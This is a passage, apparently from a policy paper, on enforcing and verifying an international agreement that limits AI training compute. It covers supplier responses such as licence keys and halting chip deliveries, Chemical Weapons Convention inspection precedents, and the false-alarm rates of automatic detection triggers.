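| Ending spares and repairs | Slow loss of capacity | The host can take parts from other servers |
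| Ending software support | No new versions or fixes | Installed software keeps running |
| Closing cloud access | Immediate for rented chips | No effect on chips that the violator runs itself |
| Sanctions | None directly | They work slowly and need other countries' support |
| Withholding a licence key | Chips stop when the current licence expires | The chips need this feature and must resist tampering |

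Ending the supply of spares would delay the 386-day run only slightly. If 10% of the chips failed each year and the host could replace none of them, the run would take about 409 days. The lack of spares would have a larger effect over several years.

Closing cloud access works quickly because the supplier can order its own companies to comply. Washington could tell an American operator of a site in the Gulf to shut out a tenant or stop work altogether. But the host government would still control the building, and might be able to seize the chips and run them with its own staff.

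Licence keys would be the most effective option for chips the host holds. Three of the eight proposals include offline licensing, in which a chip works only for a limited period unless the supplier renews its permission. Four include kill switches. With 30-day licences, the hidden chips could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the supplier stopped renewing them, or about 8% of the run. But the feature has to be built into the chips before delivery. The US Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, and smuggled older chips would not have these features. A host might also fear that the supplier would use the keys to win an unrelated dispute.

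If the supplier can't stop the chips remotely, someone has to cut the power or enter the building, which requires either the host's cooperation or force.

### Leverage and protection

A supplier's influence depends on what it has yet to deliver. Suppose Qatar receives its 300,000 chips in three equal yearly shipments. The United States can still withhold 200,000 chips after the first shipment, but only replacements and newer models after the third. A supplier that wants to keep its influence should spread deliveries out and make each one conditional on the recipient passing the most recent inspection.

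Using that influence would also hurt the supplier. Two thirds of Qatar's allowance is for data centres that American companies operate, so a complete halt would mostly deprive American companies of capacity. Washington could instead threaten to withhold only the chips meant for Qatar's own company, QAI, which would be a smaller but more believable threat.

A government may also value a partner too much to punish it, as when the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their rules. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Syria. GPIL's *Germany works to strengthen the international response*, a University of Bonn page, reproduces a statement in which the German government regretted that Russia and China had vetoed UN sanctions on Syrians held responsible for chemical attacks. The UN and the OPCW had already confirmed the attacks, so better evidence would probably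 not have prevented the vetoes.

The United States could use its own veto to protect a Gulf partner in the same way. It could also keep delivering chips, which would require no vote. A deal therefore gives one government more power to respond to a violation, but the violation may go unpunished if that government prefers to tolerate it.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). This record is consistent with Andersson Sundén and colleagues' argument that states don't request these inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. But if states without patrons have also escaped challenge inspections, patronage can't be the whole explanation.

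A patron would also find it hard to block a challenge inspection by formal means, because no single state can veto one. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if a three-quarters majority decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

Several other explanations are consistent with the record. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before requesting an inspection, while the European Union reads the treaty as making consultation optional. The accuser must also specify the site and explain its suspicion, which may reveal intelligence. An inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and might help the accused.

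States also have less confrontational options. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government pressed Russia to answer questions submitted under the same article of the treaty. The OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. Russia's support for Syria didn't prevent the investigation in Douma, but it had a clearer effect later, when the Security Council voted on punishment.

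Some obstacles are administrative. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. An AI agreement could avoid delays by settling arrangements for visas, airports and equipment before inspections begin.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

OPCW staff can't open an investigation on their own initiative. Only member states can act on an allegation, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its members. For AI, the automatic trigger in the Uppsala proposal would remove this dependence on member states.

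Because real violations would be rare, most alarms would be false. In the earlier example, a network of 1,000 innocent sites produces about 20 false alarms a month. If one more site is hiding a forbidden run, and the network has a 50% chance of flagging it each month, only about one alarm in 41 would be real.

If a second check, such as satellite images or a records request, cleared 95% of the innocent sites and kept 90% of the guilty ones, about one false alarm a month would remain, and nearly a third of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but a cryptocurrency mine, for example, could produce a false alarm in both. The second check also takes time, and the delay matters much more for a 96-day run than for a 386-day one.

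An alarm should automatically lead to questions and a visit, not punishment. If alarms could restart development in Gan's model, false alarms would destroy the agreement. With a 2% monthly chance of a mistaken restart, the chance of at least one within 18 months would be about 30%. Gan leaves out this risk by assuming that every finding is true and public.

Automatic consequences make more sense for a refused visit than for a forbidden run, because inspectors can establish a refusal much more easily. A supply deal could suspend the next delivery if inspectors had not entered a flagged site within, say, ten days. The supplier would not have to accuse its partner of anything. It could still waive the suspension to protect that partner, but if the deal were public, other governments would know it had done so.
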